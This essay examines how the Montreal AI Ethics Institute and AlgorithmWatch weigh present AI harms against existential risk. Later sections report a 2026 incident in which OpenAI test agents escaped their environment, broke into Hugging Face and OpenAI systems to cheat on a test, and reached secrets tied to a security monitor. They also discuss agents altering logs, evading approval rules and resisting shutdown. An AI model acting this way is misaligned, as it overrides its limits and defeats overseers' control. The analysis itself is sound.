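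He also quotes the 2023 pause letter among the company announcements. But the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, is a non-profit that doesn't sell AI models, and the pause it wanted would have applied to every laboratory. Some signatories may have had commercial motives, but those would not explain why the institute organised the letter. In his last quotation, from 4 June 2026, Anthropic says it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development. A cynic can read this as positioning, since supporting an option requires little of a company until somebody uses it.

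Knowing the companies' motives would not settle whether their warnings are true. Anthropic could profit from saying that a model finds serious software flaws, but the claim could still be true, and outside experts can test it. Most of the column is about misuse by customers. It mentions an existential threat to humanity only once, as one of the fears that the industry spreads, and never examines the arguments for it.

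MAIEI's editors introduced the column with an unsigned note, the closest the institute is known to have come to commenting on the subject in its own voice. The note describes the idea that AI is dangerous as "a common narrative" among executives that "helps keep regulators at bay", and presents rigorous research as a better source of information about AI than industry leaders. The editors were summarising somebody else's argument, but they didn't distance themselves from it, and the column carries no disclaimer like the one in recent SAIER volumes. The note is reasonable evidence that they distrust companies that talk about danger, but it doesn't show that they reject the danger itself, which many researchers outside those companies also take seriously.

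### Safety and a pause in Volume 8

Two weeks before the column appeared, MAIEI invited essays on what had become of international governance and AI safety. It suggested three topics for "The Governance Vacuum", the first chapter it proposed for Volume 8. The title of the first topic, "After the Pause That Never Came", echoes the 2023 letter, but the description is about international agreements that governments promised and failed to deliver, not whether anyone should have stopped training large models. The second was "What Happened to AI Safety?", and the third was how the shared language of responsible AI was splitting among camps concerned with safety, rights, innovation, national security and labour.

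The table sets the proposals against the nearest published titles, from the lists given by AIhub and in the volume's opening pages.

| Proposed in May 2026 | Nearest title in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| After the Pause That Never Came | Can AI Governance Keep Pace? Five Challenges and the Road Ahead |
| What Happened to AI Safety? | Oversight built for another era |
| Agentic AI – Accountability at Speed | Agentic AI – accountability at speed |

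The first match is an essay in the introduction that MAIEI placed just after one on building a shared evidence base. The second is a loose match, since the chapter on oversight belongs to a part about surveillance and warfare. No chapter title mentions AI safety or a pause, but an essay within a chapter could still discuss either, and a proposed topic can be dropped only because nobody offered a good piece on it.

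In the call, MAIEI treated the weakening of safety institutes as a problem, just as it did the weakening of responsible-AI teams. This suggests, if only weakly, that it did not see AI safety as merely a distraction. But its concern was for independent scrutiny, which someone can want without expecting a catastrophe.

### Agents and accountability

The chapter on agents remained under its original title, and its subject is where MAIEI's interests come closest to those of safety researchers. An AI agent uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, such as booking travel or processing a claim. The call describes this as a shift from overseeing what a system produces to overseeing its actions, which often happen faster than anyone can review them. The central question is who is responsible when an agent makes a transaction or causes harm.

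If an agent processing welfare claims for a government agency wrongly stopped someone's payments, a log would show which data it used and what it did. A limit on its authority could have required an official to approve the decision, and the claimant would need someone to appeal to. The call is for work on all of these safeguards, as well as on testing agents in isolated environments, restricting their access to other systems, and identifying decisions that people should never delegate to them.

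Safety researchers recommend many of the same controls, but they also raise the harder problem of an agent that works around them. Logs help only if the agent can't alter them, and an approval rule helps only if the agent can't act without approval. Liability applies after the event, so it can compensate the welfare claimant but would be useless after a disaster that left nobody to sue or no court to hear the case. The call's framing suits the failures organisations are most likely to meet soon, but it does little to address an agent that resists control.

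That possibility was in the news while the institute was finishing the volume. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*). Days earlier, two former Anthropic safety researchers had said that existential threats were getting too little attention.

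MAIEI published issue 199 of its newsletter, *The AI Ethics Brief*, three days after Amodei's warning. According to the website summary, the issue covered open-weight models (which anyone can download), credit for a disputed mathematical proof, and control over autonomous weapons. The next three issues, through 27 October, dealt with the institute's founding question of whom AI is for, the fragility that can come with adopting it, America's dependence on private firms for AI security, and agents. None of the titles or summaries mentions extinction or the September warnings, though the full issues may discuss the warnings. No separate reply is known. In the summary of issue 202, the institute asked "who gets a say" in agents, as it does about most kinds of AI.

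## Does the case for putting present harms first hold up?

Writers for MAIEI have given three reasons for dealing with present-day harms before existential risk: talk of extinction is a distraction, it helps AI companies avoid accountability, and it is too speculative to guide policy. Work on biased software or surveillance pricing is worth doing even without these arguments, but they matter for the harder claim that such problems should take priority. There is little evidence for the distraction claim. Companies' motives are a good reason to check their warnings rather than dismiss them. The objection that extinction risk is too speculative still has some force, though less than in 2025.

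### Is existential risk a distraction?

Pownall and Kanayama made the distraction claim mildly in their op-ed, worrying that existential risk might overshadow urgent concerns. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue more firmly in *AI and the falling sky* that extinction makes headlines and so diverts attention from harms already happening.

The claim holds only if attention or money is limited, work on existential risk draws on the same supply as work on present-day harms, and work on present-day harms gets less than it otherwise would.

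The first condition is easy to accept, since a parliamentary committee has a limited number of sitting days. The second is less obvious. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) complain that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into AI safety research. But Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for recommending malaria prevention. Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan asking why anyone would pay for anti-malarial nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". If the money would otherwise have gone to malaria prevention, spending it on AI safety hurt people at risk of malaria but took nothing from research on biased algorithms.

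The best test of the third condition concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines about existential risk, with their opening lines. Other groups read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what effects AI could have, how likely those effects were within ten years, or how significant they would be.

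The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so they corrected for the chance that some results would look significant by luck.

| What participants rated | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
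| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2), not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2), borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it three weeks later. Even after reading about extinction, people still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

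This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about whether the risks compete for limited attention, because participants could give every risk the highest rating. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, which would force a choice, but the article's test of distraction relies on the ratings. The test also measures the effect of one short reading session, and months of news coverage may have a different effect.

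Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) report in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that, after the 2023 letters, Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew, and organisations working on those harms kept receiving money. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper is not a neutral source.

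Legislation did not fit the distraction claim either. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. The best counterexample is Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues answer that international meetings naturally focus on global dangers, just as climate summits prioritise warming over local air pollution.

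The surveys and search data don't show what would have happened if nobody had mentioned extinction. ChatGPT increased interest in almost everything to do with AI, so present-day harms could have gained attention and still received less than they otherwise would have. The data also don't show how a regulator with twenty staff divides their time, or which applications a foundation turned down. Finding out whether resources were diverted would require comparing budgets, staffing records and grant decisions with a credible estimate of what those bodies would have done otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this would achieve little.

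A better test of the distraction claim began in September 2026, when warnings about extinction dominated the news for a week. Until then, according to *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026), politicians who debated AI regulation had mostly discussed data centres, jobs, mental health, discrimination and civil liberties. If the claim is right, bills on present-day harms should have received less legislative time since the warnings. It is too early to tell, but the Canadian committee studying algorithmic pricing still heard from Butalid two months after them.

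### Do companies use distant risks to avoid accountability?

Kherroubi Garcia's column and the op-ed both suggest that AI companies benefit from talking about danger. Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient danger for companies to discuss because it costs them nothing today. They reason that companies will keep profiting as long as AI stays under control, and that nobody will care about profits if it doesn't.

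The warnings of September 2026 came at a suspicious time, when Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with him in a post and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Many people took the post for either a blunder or "fear marketing", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

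Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which would be an odd way to market the company to prospective shareholders. In a post quoted by AfroTech, Coxon denied that his warning was a stunt and said that executives tend to soften their fears when they speak to the press. His denial proves little by itself, but a wish to raise the company's share price doesn't obviously explain why he would resign and criticise it.

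Many of the people who warn about extinction don't work for AI companies. Brauner and Chan (2023), who helped collect signatures for the 2023 extinction statement, say in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that most signatories were academics outside the industry, including more than 100 professors of AI. Academics have interests too, such as winning grants, but a theory about how companies protect their profits doesn't explain why these people signed.

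Self-interest can also favour the opposite argument. While he was Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg doubted futuristic predictions about AI and said its current problems deserved full attention. Meta was developing advanced models and had reasons to dislike rules aimed at them. If motive were enough to discredit an argument, Clegg's job would discredit the distraction claim.

A conflict of interest is still a reason to be careful about the remedies that companies propose. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and Amodei said this might sometimes need an exemption from competition law. An agreement between rivals might make AI safer, but it might also protect their market position. Kahn reports that Amodei also promised to let independent evaluators work permanently at Anthropic's offices. People who distrust Anthropic should welcome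 that, although it would be better if a regulator chose the evaluators.

Audits of this kind are useful whichever danger someone cares about most. Brauner and Chan point out that outside auditors have already found bias in facial recognition and could also look for systems that evade human control. They also want meaningful human oversight of critical decisions. Such oversight might have helped the tens of thousands of families whom the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused of fraud, partly on the basis of AI risk profiles, and it would limit what an unreliable agent could do. But an auditor who compares error rates between ethnic groups won't discover whether an agent can break out of a test environment, so a law would have to require both checks.

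### Is the risk too speculative to guide policy?

*Risks vs. Harms* contrasts speculative risks with harms that have already happened. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further, calling the case for existential risk a "speculative hypothesis" that an investment bubble has amplified. Loi and colleagues object to the probability estimates used in that case. They argue that anyone can check the odds of a coin toss by tossing it many times, but a survey of AI researchers collects only personal judgments about something that has never happened. Multiplying even a small probability by the number of people who might ever live then gives a figure large enough to outweigh any present concern.

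The Institute is right that estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are uncertain. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates as high as 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, says 10–20% and calls all such figures wild guesses. Forecasters also disagree about what they are estimating, since some mean extinction and others include humanity's loss of control over society.

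However, the case for acting doesn't depend on people who haven't been born. About eight billion people are alive now, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means an expected loss of eight million lives. To ignore the risk, a government would need good reason to think the probability is much lower than that, and disagreement among experts isn't such a reason. The worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar* defends that principle against a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday.

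People can also reduce a risk without knowing its size. Jecker and colleagues, who are sceptical of "calamity thinking", recommend a standard method that treats risk as hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability. A company can reduce the hazard by improving its safety culture, exposure by building safety in from the start, and vulnerability by preparing for emergencies.

By autumn 2026, the evidence included actual incidents as well as surveys. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. AI agents running on them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, to cheat on the test, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.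 They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a tool that monitored OpenAI's security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

These incidents make one part of the argument for existential risk much less speculative. Safety researchers had long predicted what they call instrumental convergence, in which an AI system pursuing almost any goal would find certain intermediate steps useful, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. OpenAI's agents were pursuing a test score when they acquired access that nobody had meant them to have. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what the researchers had intended.

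The breach also weakens a common reassurance, made in Noema's 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, that there would be several natural checkpoints at which people could reduce the danger. A sealed test environment is one of these, and it failed even though OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier. People eventually discovered the breach, so a later checkpoint worked. But the agents were far less capable than the superintelligence that worries safety researchers, which might hide its actions better.

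The warnings from inside the industry add less. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, The Washington Times (2026) reports. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that September, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment improves. Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents came the same week. These people know the technology well, and some have seen models that the public hasn't. But several had made similar forecasts for years, and repeating a forecast doesn't make it more likely to be true.

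It remains unproved that AI could cause human extinction. OpenAI had lowered its models' cybersecurity restrictions for the test, according to Quartz (2026), so their behaviour may not show what its ordinary products would do. Cheating on a test is also very different from trying to disempower humanity. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause a loss of human control, though the report came out before the breach. Axios lists what AI would still need to do much better, including planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting attempts to shut it down.

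For policy, it matters how much a given rule depends on the forecast. The incidents alone justify standards for test environments and a duty to report escapes, even for someone who dismisses the risk of extinction. A ban on training more capable models would have far greater downsides, so justifying it requires a stronger belief that the danger is real.

### How present-day harms could contribute to existential risk

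Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that some present-day harms could make an existential catastrophe more likely. In the arguments so far, present-day harms and existential risk were competing priorities. The paper borrows the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord, meaning something that raises the chance of a catastrophe or makes people less able to respond to one, but need not be a catastrophe itself. War between great powers is the usual example, because it could push countries towards nuclear or biological weapons.

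Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace several routes from AI that already existed in 2022, through surveillance, cyberattacks, arms races and carbon emissions. One of the clearest starts with social media and ends with a pandemic:

1. A platform uses AI to choose posts that will keep people looking at the screen. Posts that provoke anger or fear do this well, so the system promotes them.
2. Users see more misleading and divisive material. They trust governments and health authorities less, and politicians find it harder to compromise.
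3. A dangerous new virus appears, and containing it depends on quarantine, masks and vaccination.
4. Many people refuse to cooperate because they don't believe the official advice.
5. The virus spreads further than it would have done, and more people die. If it were deadly enough, civilisation might not recover.

The early steps are the most convincing. False claims about vaccines did spread widely on social media during the COVID-19 pandemic, although it is hard to say how much of the resulting distrust AI caused. The last step is the weakest. COVID-19 killed millions of people without bringing civilisation close to collapse, so collapse by this route would take a far worse virus, and the paper gives no probability for one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their own comparisons between routes highly uncertain. Anyone who rejects AI takeover as too speculative has similar reason to doubt this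 route.

Its advantage is that the first steps are worth preventing anyway. Better recommendation systems would help people even if no pandemic came. Brauner and Chan suggest another connection, that the same technical failure can cause both small and large harms. They describe a health system that was supposed to give care to the patients who needed it most, but used past spending to measure need. Because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, the system discriminated against them. OpenAI's agents similarly pursued a high test score at the expense of what the test was for. Learning how to prevent that kind of mistake could help with both problems.

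But the bridging view leaves a choice to make, because a government could fix every recommendation system in the country and still have no rules about containing AI agents.

### How AlgorithmWatch answers the question

AlgorithmWatch, which like MAIEI works on discrimination, labour, data centres and democratic control of AI, has published the kind of explicit statement MAIEI could make. In a September 2025 paper by Loi and colleagues, written in the organisation's voice throughout, AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general cognitive abilities, as the sole focus.

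Besides the charge of false precision, the paper makes two main criticisms of people who give priority to extinction. The first is that they treat AGI as inevitable, so the public can discuss how to control it but not whether to build it. The second is that extinction looks like a neutral concern because everybody opposes it, which lets experts avoid political disputes about rights and power. AlgorithmWatch would put rights and public participation first and also install "robust guardrails for the uncertain future".

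The complaint about inevitability is a fair criticism of some technology executives, but it doesn't fit people who campaign for a pause, since they think governments can prevent dangerous systems from being built. The paper also says that near-term and long-term perspectives will stay at odds as long as one side gives overwhelming weight to unlikely extinction events. That may be true of someone who counts trillions of future lives, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger, who thinks the chance of such an event is above 10% within ten years and could therefore justify his concern by counting only people alive today.

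AlgorithmWatch says less about what its guardrails would be. It cites its own human rights impact assessments, research on election misinformation, and investigations into data centres, working conditions and discrimination. This work is valuable, but none of it would have stopped an agent from leaving a test environment. The paper came out ten months before the Hugging Face breach, when the omission was easier to defend.

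The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's closest equivalent to AlgorithmWatch's paper is its press release for Volume 7, in which it called for a "shift from hype to accountability". AlgorithmWatch would probably agree. But in its paper, AlgorithmWatch also explains where it stands on long-term risk and why, so readers can disagree with its reasons without having to work out its position from a collection of signed essays.
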